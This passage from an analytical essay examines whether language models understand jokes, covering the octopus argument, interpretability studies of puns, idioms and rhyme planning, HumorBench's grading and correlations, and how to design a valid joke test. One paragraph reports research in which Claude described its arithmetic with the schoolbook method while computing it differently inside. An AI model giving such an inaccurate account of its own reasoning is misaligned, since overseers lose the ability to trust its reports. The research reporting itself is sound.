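3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn which intents go with which expressions.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

A story illustrates the third step. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and she suspects nothing. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear and has no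 idea what she needs. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the same emergency on it.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer describes how language models fail. That doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations marked as successful or not. PaLM, which explained jokes in 2022, was trained only to predict text. Most current models have also learned from images or from people's ratings of their answers, so the second step does not strictly apply to them.

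The third step is doubtful even for pure text. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has trained on all the Java code programmers have shared on GitHub and must predict a program's output. They think this would be unfair, because the code doesn't show what happens when it runs. But they concede that GitHub also contains unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should produce, and that a learner able to recognize these would have partial grounding. Ordinary writing contains similar evidence, because people often record what happened after they did something, such as leaving milk on the stove or telling the boss a joke about the boss.

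Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate without seeing any translated texts. They write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it would instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. One could likewise say that if a model explains every joke correctly, explaining jokes never required understanding. No performance could then count against their argument, which would depend entirely on its definition of meaning.

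### What "stochastic parrot" means

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a stochastic parrot, in their sense, strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

To call a language model a stochastic parrot is to claim that it means nothing by its sentences and that readers supply the sense themselves, as A did with the octopus's compliment. People often take the phrase to mean that models repeat what they have read. A correct explanation of a new joke would disprove that, but a stochastic parrot can also produce new sentences, because it recombines its material.

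Some explanations leave more for the reader to supply than others. Readers had to fill in a lot themselves when PaLM made only a general remark about anti-jokes, but they have very little to add to a full explanation of the banker pun.

### Meaning as the role a word plays

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step of the octopus argument. They point out that many words have meaning without referring to anything. Nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but everyone understands the phrase. There is no king of San Francisco, yet people can reason about where he would live.

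Even the meanings of words for ordinary objects seem to depend on more than the objects. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, or replace them with radio tags inside the envelope, and people would still recognize them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill think this is because "postage stamp" gets its meaning mainly from its connections with "payment", "letter" and "delivery", a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. On this view, a model that has learned the right connections has learned a good part of the meaning, and it can learn them from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can similarly work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

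Attardo connects language models to semantic field theory, which Jost Trier proposed in 1931. In this theory, a word's meaning consists of its relations to neighboring words, so "fear" gets its meaning partly from its differences from "dread" and "worry". Attardo describes the models as an unintended implementation of the theory on a massive scale. If he is right, they are well suited to jokes that contrast two scripts.

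One objection is that a dictionary also relates words to one another, and nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a large body of text contains far more relations than a dictionary does. They cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the arrangement of colors, such as which ones are close together. In related work, models had evidently learned a lot from text, since they needed only a few examples to match their color words to actual colors, but they did need those examples. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, since they regard reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others.

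Another reply still requires words to refer to things, but doesn't require each speaker to have had contact with those things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. The argument works better for galaxies than for tickling, because most people would say that someone who had never felt tickling was missing something.

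### Prediction and the divided field

Hinton, who treats joke explanation as a criterion of understanding, thinks that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. Bender and Koller start from a similar observation but conclude that the octopus in their thought experiment would eventually fail, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. The progress of language models since 2020 favors Hinton's view, but it doesn't show that what the models do instead of memorizing includes grounding words in the world.

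*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a 2022 survey that asked 480 people who work on language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one percent said yes. The question was about what is possible in principle, so someone could say yes and still think that no existing model understood anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites the survey as evidence of a split, although the survey is now more than four years old and opinions may have changed.

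Recent statements about humor mostly leave grounding aside. Zangari and Marcuzzo concluded in 2025 that language models have a "limited understanding of pun mechanisms", but they based this on the models' mistakes with broken puns, so a model that stopped making those mistakes would overcome their objection. *Jokes Aside*, from 2026, states that large models "can understand and produce humor", but criticizes how little their inner workings explain about humor. When asked in his 2025 talk whether AI gets humor, Attardo answered, "Sort of." These authors seem to use "understand" to mean something like "handle reliably", a definition Bender and Koller would not accept.

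### Three jokes

The disagreement is easier to assess with particular jokes, because they depend on the world outside the text to different degrees.

The pun about the banker who lost interest depends on relations among words that are common in text. Conceptual role theory predicts that a model can comprehend this joke completely. The octopus argument doesn't predict a wrong explanation either, since the statistics of the words may be enough to produce a right one. If a model wrongly finds a pun in a sentence about a teacher who lost interest, a lack of grounding doesn't explain the mistake well, because the text contained everything the model needed. Mistakes with puns on words that sound alike, such as "peace" and "piece", may instead come from the model never having heard the words.

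A second joke depends on a bodily sensation: "My leg fell asleep during the sermon. I envied it until it woke up." The speaker envies the leg because it is missing a dull sermon, and stops because a numb leg prickles painfully when the feeling returns. Mitchell and Krakauer use tickling to make the skeptics' point. People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas a language model can connect the word only with other words.

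A model can still explain the joke about the leg, because people have written plenty about pins and needles. The two views lead to different predictions about bodily facts that everyone knows but hardly anyone writes down. For example, the joke still works if it ends "until I tried to stand on it", but not if it ends "until I looked at it". If grounding matters for comprehension, models should make more mistakes with such variations than with jokes about subjects that are equally rare in print but learned from books, such as inheritance tax. If a word's role is enough, their mistakes should depend on how much people have written about a subject, whatever it is. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. If a model did equally well on both, the skeptic could still truthfully say that it had never had pins and needles, but the disagreement would then be only about the word "understand".

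The third joke depends on what a speaker intends. At two in the morning a guest asks his host whether he is keeping her up. "Not at all," she says. "We usually get up about now." She is telling him to go home, and a listener who hears only a remark about her sleeping habits has missed the joke. This fits Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as recovering the intent behind the words. But the host exists only in the joke, so a human reader has no more evidence of her intent than a model does. Both have to rely on what they have learned about late guests and polite hosts.

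A real host's circumstances give further clues to what she means. She may be holding the guest's coat, or she may be a baker who really does get up at two. A model that gets only her words cannot tell which she means, though someone who sees the coat or knows about the bakery can. Both views predict this failure and predict that the model will do better if somebody describes the coat or connects a camera. They differ on whether a model that gets all its information from text can be said to grasp anybody's intentions.

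For most jokes, then, the views predict much the same behavior. P3 is defensible if "understanding a joke" means comprehending its point. If understanding a joke requires grounding in Bender and Koller's sense, P3 is false for any system trained only on text. That follows from their definition, so testing the system on jokes would be pointless.

### Why behavior may not settle it

Even if we accept P3, P2 remains open, because a good answer can come from a bad method. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an older language model from Google, had to choose the statement that fitted an argument, and did nearly as well as people. Other researchers then found that many of the answers could be predicted from words such as "not". Once they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

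Writers of broken jokes try to remove clues in the same way, but they can remove only the ones they have thought of. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that very large models can use statistical patterns too subtle for people to notice. If so, we could not be certain that any test excludes those patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues, in their work on potemkin understanding, give a similar warning about tests designed for people.

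This suspicion can go too far. If a model's patterns worked for every possible joke, including broken ones, it would be odd to keep calling them shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether such a system would have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. But no finite test covers every joke, so it would help to look at what happens inside the model.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model's internal states are the only place to look for meaning, because on their theory meaning depends on how those states relate to one another. Bender and Koller don't think examining them would reveal meaning, because the states have no established connection with anything outside language. Evidence from inside a model is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute over grounding, but it can help with P2 by showing whether the model used both meanings of a word or only produced the kind of sentence that usually follows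 a pun.

### Double meanings inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token, which researchers can read or change. In a method called activation patching, they run the model on two texts, copy the numbers from one point in one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model was using the information at that point.

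In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied how three models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, process words with two meanings, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief." The models' internal representations of the two meanings differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again towards the end. But swapping the representations in the late layers still moved the models' predictions towards the other meaning, so the models were still using the difference between them.

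One example for the swapping experiment pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing", which is puzzling because these models read from left to right and have the same information in both sentences when they reach "bank". A swap at that word would change nothing. The broader result is also about telling a word's meanings apart, whereas a pun requires the reader to use both meanings in the same sentence.

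Idioms come closer to puns. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave a small Llama model unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" would fit the figurative meaning, and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. For each idiom, they scored each meaning by adding up the probabilities of 20 words that fitted it. They then disabled parts of the model one at a time. Disabling one early component lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Copying the relevant activity from the idiom into "He would kick the container because he was so" made the figurative words more likely, while copying activity from randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

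The model had therefore retrieved the figurative meaning without discarding the literal one, and the two meanings influenced the final prediction through partly separate pathways. This resembles the experiment in which people reading about sniffing Coke briefly had both the drug and the drink in mind. But "kick the bucket" is a fixed phrase whose second meaning the model can retrieve, whereas a reader of the joke about the doctor's wife has to construct a second meaning for "Come right in" because nobody has one stored.

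### Planned rhymes

A rhyme, like a punchline, comes at the end and works only if the words before it lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

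They found instead that "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To do this they had built a more readable copy of part of the network, made up of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea. They then changed the features in the real model:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed to suit.
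- When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.
- When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. One poem about rain ended instead with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature stood for the animal as well as the word.

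The changes to the carrot poem worked only at the line break, so the model had made its plan there. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was stringing words together without an aim, and it supports Piantadosi and Hill's 2022 guess that language models plan implicitly. However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish the successes.

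Other models can rhyme without planning in this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined open models from three families. In the largest model of each family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. When they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever did. Those two models instead used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

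These models can produce similar couplets by different methods, so a reader could not tell from the poems which models had planned ahead. The result is also a reason for caution in studying jokes, because finding both senses of "interest" in a model's activity would not show that the model used them in its explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. They asked Claude to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one route estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It might likewise work out a joke one way and explain it the way people usually do.

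### What research has found about jokes

No published study appears to have traced how a language model works out the point of a joke. The closest work is about recognizing or completing jokes.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, looked for individual units in Llama 3.1 8B that responded mainly to humor. Switching these "humor neurons" off completely raised the model's accuracy at recognizing humor by about 11 percentage points, when one would expect it to fall. The researchers then devised a gentler method that weakened selected neurons, and accuracy fell by about 4 points. But they had strengthened this method on practice data whenever accuracy failed to fall, so the drop is weak evidence that they had found the right neurons. Even the right neurons might only have helped the model recognize the form of a joke.

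Feature labels can also mislead. An automatic labeling program described one GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features, as "puns or wordplay in text". Another program described the same feature as responding to the word "pun".

Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a project from a course on the inner workings of neural networks, is groundwork for a proper study. It used 205 unfinished sentences that could end in either a pun or an ordinary word. In one, a tailor wins his court case because he had an excellent "suit" or an excellent "lawyer". Five Llama models all completed it with "lawyer". The researchers then took 50 sentences that models usually finish with an ordinary word and put either two plain sentences or two puns before each.

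| Model | Puns after two plain sentences | Puns after two puns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 64% |

The project describes the tailor joke as one no model recognizes, but a model may choose "lawyer" just because it is the more likely word. The larger models could evidently find many of the puns when the context called for them. How they found them is still unknown, since "suit" is associated with both tailors and courts, and a model might choose it by adding up the two associations without representing two readings of the sentence. The project's planned next steps are the internal experiments, which include searching for the layer where the double meaning appears and trying to switch it off.

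Lindsey and colleagues have already done a similar experiment with geography. Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so it had used the state as an intermediate step. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step one. A model could likewise explain a pun partly by working it out and partly from memory, in which case P2 would be true to some degree.

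The equivalent experiment for the banker pun would be to replace the model's representation of "banker" with that of "teacher" while it explains the joke. If the model then stops mentioning money, the "banker" representation contributed to the explanation. If it still says that banks charge interest, the financial meaning probably came from somewhere else, such as a memorized explanation.

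## From jokes to other kinds of reasoning

According to P4, a model that understands jokes also understands much else. The history of AI gives some reason to doubt this. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else, and explaining jokes might be a similarly narrow skill. To find out, researchers have compared models' scores on jokes with their scores on other tests, and have checked whether training in one subject improves performance in another.

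### HumorBench and its rubrics

The most direct evidence comes from HumorBench, a test that *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* introduced in 2025. It has about 300 captioned cartoons from the New Yorker's contest and the cartoon library Cartoonstock. A model reads a description of each cartoon and explains the caption in under 200 words. Each joke has a rubric listing one to three points the explanation should cover, and the model's score is the percentage it covers of all 499 points.

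In one cartoon, a man with an American-flag pin makes a speech in a forest while animals look on. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The rubric requires an explanation to mention the insult of calling politicians weasels and the double meaning of the word. An explanation that only described a candidate pandering to the local animals would miss both.

The researchers started with 655 points and rewrote or removed the vague ones. To find these, they ran an automatic grader ten times on each trial explanation and looked for points on which its results varied. A former New Yorker cartoon editor then approved a sample of 30. Bob Mankoff, who once held that job, co-wrote the paper, so this check may not have been independent.

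HumorBench uses GPT-4o as its grader to decide whether an explanation covers a given point. The grader agreed with human experts on 92 percent of 300 judgments. It passed about 15 percent of the answers that the experts had failed, and failed about 6.5 percent of those they had passed. The researchers conclude that the grader is lenient and that HumorBench scores are upper bounds.

That doesn't follow for the best models, because they give few answers that deserve to fail. The published rates imply that the grader's 24 or so mistakes included about 16 undeserved failures and only 8 undeserved passes. If a model really covers a share p of the points, its expected score is

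score = 0.935p + 0.148(1 − p)

A model that covers half the points would score about 54 percent, and one that covers 90 percent would score about 86 percent. The grader's errors would cancel out for a model that covers around 69 percent of the points, and even a perfect model would score only 93.5 percent. These figures assume that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model and every joke, which 300 judgments cannot establish.

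### The scores and the hard subset

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 87.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored about 80 percent. Letting Claude reason before it answered raised its score from 80.4 to 83.6 percent, but allowing more than the minimum amount of reasoning lowered the score.

Newer models appear to have no published scores. In May 2026, the leaderboard on *HumorBench*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues' website for the test, was still dated July 2025. Newer models would have little room to improve on o3 anyway if a perfect explanation of every joke would score only 93.5 percent.

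The researchers also report scores on a hard subset, where o3 scored 59.9 percent and GPT-4o 42.7 percent. But they built this subset from the 100 points that the tested models had missed most often, so the scores had to be low. If all 499 points were equally hard and each of 15 models had a 75 percent chance of covering any one of them, the models would still average only about 59 percent on the 100 points they happened to miss most often. The actual average was about 44 percent, so some points probably are harder than others, but not by as much as the scores suggest.

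The hard points also vary in quality. In one cartoon, an elf at a laptop is upset by a message from Santa that "goes way, way beyond jolly". No model explained that Santa is a boss making an advance on an employee, which is a clear failure. In another, two women watch a man sitting on a giant egg, and one doesn't know how to tell him it's not his. The rubric requires models to say that humans don't lay eggs, and only 27 percent of them did. But the caption also sounds like gossip about a man who doesn't know he isn't his child's father, and someone who explained that might think the fact about eggs too obvious to mention.

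The paper describes several of the hard examples as easy for people, but it reports no human scores. The kind of humor made little difference to how hard a point was. Wordplay accounted for 24.4 percent of all points and 19.0 percent of the hard ones, and the shares of cultural references and shocking jokes were nearly the same in both groups.

### Correlations with other tests

The researchers then compared the models' ranking on HumorBench with their rankings elsewhere. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. LM Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The researchers don't report how many models each comparison used, but the p-values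 imply the model counts in the table.

| Compared with HumorBench | Rank correlation | Models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.736 | 9 | 0.024 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.650 | 9 | 0.058 |
| ARC-AGI, without OpenAI's o-series | 0.943 | 6 | 0.005 |
| LM Arena | 0.714 | 7 | 0.071 |

The researchers left out the o-series models because the reported ARC-AGI scores came from versions tuned for that test. This is a good reason, but it leaves only six models. The formula for the rank correlation of n models is

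ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighboring models swap places and the other four stay where they are, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. A second swap between another pair of neighbors would reduce it to 0.886. The impressive figure therefore means that six models came in almost the same order on two tests.

The correlation between HumorBench and GPQA Diamond, a science test, is also less remarkable than it looks, because AI tests usually correlate about this strongly with each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared more than a dozen AI tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. Even for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and programming, the median was 0.68.

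### Why good models tend to be good at everything

People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Psychologists summarize this with a single factor, called *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a similar analysis to 19 language models' scores on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. One factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation.

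This doesn't show that models have a more general intelligence than people do. Psychologists test people from a natural population, whereas companies design each model to improve on earlier ones. Later models are therefore better than early ones at nearly everything, so any two tests will tend to agree. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell to 77 percent.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. In one task, Ruin Names, the model has to pick the small change that makes a name funny, such as "whitesnape" for the band Whitesnake. Size accounted for 52 percent of the variation in scores on this task, more than on any other task. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

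A substantial correlation remains, and part of it may well come from shared abilities. In Kearns's analysis, Ruin Names grouped most strongly with a sarcasm task and a task about how people assign blame and intention. This grouping is more relevant to P4 than a correlation with graduate physics, because understanding sarcasm and blame takes much the same knowledge of people as understanding jokes. But the analysis was exploratory, and Ruin Names is a multiple-choice task that requires no explanation.

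Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why scores rise together. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers work on one by one because customers want them all. P4 is much more plausible in the first case, but test scores would look about the same in both. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to train one ability and see what happens to the others.

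### Training on mathematics and science

HumorBench includes two comparisons of this kind. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its V3 model further on mathematical and scientific problems. On the hard subset, V3 scored 39.6 percent and R1-Zero scored 51.2 percent. DeepSeek-R1, whose extra training also included other material such as reading comprehension, scored the same as R1-Zero. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which had extra training only in mathematics and programming, also did better than the model it was based on.

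These results are stronger evidence than the correlations because each compares a model with a closely related one of the same size. They also suggest that the gain didn't come from memorized jokes, since mathematical problems contain no cartoon captions or explanations of them. The extra training apparently taught the models a skill useful for both math and humor, perhaps trying an interpretation, noticing that it fails and looking for another.

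However, V3 already earned 72.2 percent of the HumorBench points, so the gain accounts for only part of the score. V3 had learned from ordinary text, which may have included some of the jokes. The extra training may also have made the model better at searching its memory, for example by going through its associations with weasels until one fits.

The grading is also a problem. R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus included their reasoning in their answers, and the researchers graded up to the last 1,000 tokens of it, several times the 200 words the instructions allowed. A model that considers three interpretations in its answer is more likely to mention the right one, and the grader had instructions not to penalize extra material. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from longer answers. Claude's score rose when it reasoned first, which suggests that reasoning does help, but Claude's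 training wasn't limited to science.

Other research suggests that skills transfer only under some conditions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that mathematical training carried over to other tasks much better when models practiced by trial and reward than when they imitated worked solutions. Models trained by imitation often got worse at other tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a small model became better at mathematics after training on any of four subjects, but hardly improved at logic or puzzles unless it trained on those subjects. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still described the extent of this transfer as "actively debated".

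The HumorBench result suggests that training in mathematics helps with jokes, but P4 makes the reverse claim, that ability with jokes is a sign of other abilities. A better test of P4 would train a model on jokes alone and measure its reasoning about other things. Even transfer from one kind of joke to another is incomplete. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) trained models to recognize some kinds of humor and tested them on others, and one model reached 75 percent accuracy on an unfamiliar collection. The paper describes the evidence in people as mixed, since different kinds of joke share some mechanisms but also require special skills, such as sensitivity to ambiguous language.

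### Uneven ability

We often judge people by one difficult task. If a visitor from abroad explains the caption about the weasel, we assume that she can also follow a news report about an election. That is usually safe to assume, because few people learn to explain political puns in a foreign language without learning much else along the way.

Language models' abilities are much less even than people's, and researchers call them "jagged". According to VentureBeat, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report notes that models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI.

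This is compatible with the high correlations between tests, because the correlations only compare models with one another. Suppose that every model scored between 80 and 90 percent on jokes and between 10 and 20 percent on clocks, with the models in the same order on both. The rank correlation would be a perfect 1, but even the best model would score no more than 20 percent on clocks. P4 depends on how well a model does at other tasks, not just on whether it beats other models.

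Trouble with clocks is still weak evidence against P4, since telling the time from a clock face has little to do with working out a joke. Apple researchers used a more relevant test, an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks kiwis on each of three days and five of the last day's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The size doesn't affect the total, but adding such details made several models do much worse. To get a joke, a listener likewise has to work out which odd details matter. A model that could do this in jokes but not in simple stories would be a real problem for P4. However, models have become far better at mathematics since those experiments, so current ones may not fail this way.

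Models' abilities may be uneven even within humor. *LaughBench*, a 2026 forum post, calls the ability to tell new jokes that make people laugh a robust sign of general intelligence. None of the models made its writer, the only judge, laugh, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable occasionally raised a smile. Hinton, who judges models by whether they can explain jokes, reached a much more favorable conclusion. The disagreement shows that conclusions about a model's wider abilities depend heavily on which ability one takes as evidence of them.

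The best argument for P4 is that jokes can be about anything. Go has one board and one set of rules, whereas the HumorBench cartoons involve sharks, groceries, bedtime routines and the Macy's parade. A model that explains hundreds of them must have used knowledge from many parts of life. But explaining a joke often requires only a little knowledge of its subject. To explain the weasel caption, a model has to know that politicians want votes and that "weasel" is an insult, but not how an election works or what a voter should do if such a candidate wins.

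## What a sound test would need

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A spelling test is a good measure of spelling but a poor one of intelligence, even though clever children often spell well. Similarly, a test that uses published jokes may accurately measure how well a model explains them without showing whether the model works them out.

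Many tests of language models come with little evidence of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced such tests. Seventy-eight percent of the papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave any evidence that the test measured that ability, 32 percent compared models with people, and 16 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

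A joke test should therefore start by defining what it measures. For P1 and P2, that is comprehension, so judgments of how funny a joke is should not affect the score. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir asked seven professional joke writers to rate how funny a typical American audience would find 80 short texts, on a scale from 0 to 3. All seven gave the same rating to only 20 percent of the texts. The writers had more than 120 years of combined television experience, so they probably understood the jokes and disagreed about the audience.

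Kearns describes two further signs of construct validity, a concept psychologists have used since 1955. A test should agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). For jokes, a model's score for explaining them should correlate more with its score for rejecting broken ones than with its score in graduate physics.

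### Using human tests on models

A test that works well for people may measure something else in a model. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

The property they want researchers to check is measurement invariance. If X is a set of answers, ξ is the ability behind them and g is the group a test-taker belongs to, it requires that

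F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F gives the probabilities of the possible answers. In words, two test-takers with the same ability should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they come from. Suppose that 95 percent of the people who explain a joke correctly also notice when somebody has broken it, but only 50 percent of the models do. A correct explanation would then probably indicate different things in people and in models.

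Researchers disagree about how often human tests fail in this way. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) gave four older models, from GPT-3.5 to LLaMA-3, a questionnaire about accepting new technology, and found that their answers generally met the usual standards of validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues, models' scores on such tests did not predict their behavior in related tasks. Both findings could be right, since a test can work for one trait and fail for another. For jokes, it makes sense to give people and models the same items and compare their patterns of mistakes as well as their total scores.

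Sühr and colleagues also borrow a standard from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought that a good test should put a theory in "grave danger" of being proved wrong. Many comparisons between models and people fail to meet this standard. On a personality questionnaire, for example, the average person scores near the middle of the scale. A model that always picks the same option can also score near the middle, because some statements are worded in reverse, and so appear to have a human personality. Famous jokes are an equally weak test of comprehension, because a model can explain them from memory.

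### Fresh jokes and their broken twins

The test therefore needs fresh jokes from several writers, because a model could pick up one writer's habits as a template after a few examples. The writers should also come from several cultures. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) points out that people from educated, industrialized and rich countries have written a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. A test made up of American jokes would show little about how well a model understands jokes from elsewhere.

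Models should not write the test jokes. In the student dissertation *Are You Joking?*, MacNeil (2025) had ChatGPT-4o judge and explain 60 jokes, 50 of which it had written. Having the model write jokes saved effort, but a model may do unusually well on its own kind of text. MacNeil was also the only human judge.

The test should pair every joke with a version in which one small change removes the joke. For example, "Our new lifeguard is so dedicated that he's taking swimming lessons on his days off" is funny because the lessons are supposed to show his dedication but also show that he can't swim properly. If "taking" is changed to "giving", the sentence just describes a hard-working lifeguard.

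Unlike the broken puns in PunBreak, this twin is an ordinary sentence, so a model can't reject it just for being odd, and a helpful reader has nothing to repair. It also keeps "lifeguard" and "swimming" together, so a model can't use the association between those words to identify which version is the joke.

An older test shows how hard it is to write such pairs. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2012, used sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." The model had to say what was too small. Changing "small" to "large" changed the answer from the suitcase to the trophy, so getting both right seemed to require knowledge of the world. As Ivanova recounts, models scored above 90 percent by 2020, but more than a tenth of the items turned out to have shortcuts. In a sentence about a racecar and a school bus, for instance, a model could match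 "fast" with "racecar" without using the rest of the sentence. When researchers later deleted half of each sentence, which should have made the questions unanswerable, models still did better than chance.

Joke writers can use that check too. They can remove the mention of the lifeguard and ask a model whether "He's so dedicated that he's taking swimming lessons on his days off" is a joke. If the model still calls this a joke more often than it does the version with "giving", it may be responding to the word "taking". Other pairs should then use "giving" in the joke and "taking" in the twin.

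### Several questions about each joke

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models and people visual puzzles in which a few examples illustrate a rule for changing a colored grid. Test-takers had to apply the rule to a new grid and also state it. Asking for the rule revealed that when OpenAI's o3 worked from grids written as numbers, about 27 percent of its correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. Some of the models' rules relied on the arbitrary code numbers for the colors. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of people's rules.

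The extra question also showed that grid scores alone can understate a model's ability to find rules. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the rule for 23.5 percent of the puzzles but solved only 5.8 percent.

For jokes, five questions would cover most of what comprehension involves:

1. Is this a joke?
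2. What is its point, if it has one?
3. Which small change would ruin it?
4. Who would miss it?
5. What follows about the characters?

A model might answer any one of these questions from a stock formula, but a formula that works for the second would help little with the third or the fifth. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) likewise argues for using more than one cognitive test on models generally, since any single result may be an artifact of the task.

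Test-takers should answer in their own words. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* avoids multiple choice because the options can hint at the punchline. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment in which reordering the options changed models' scores.

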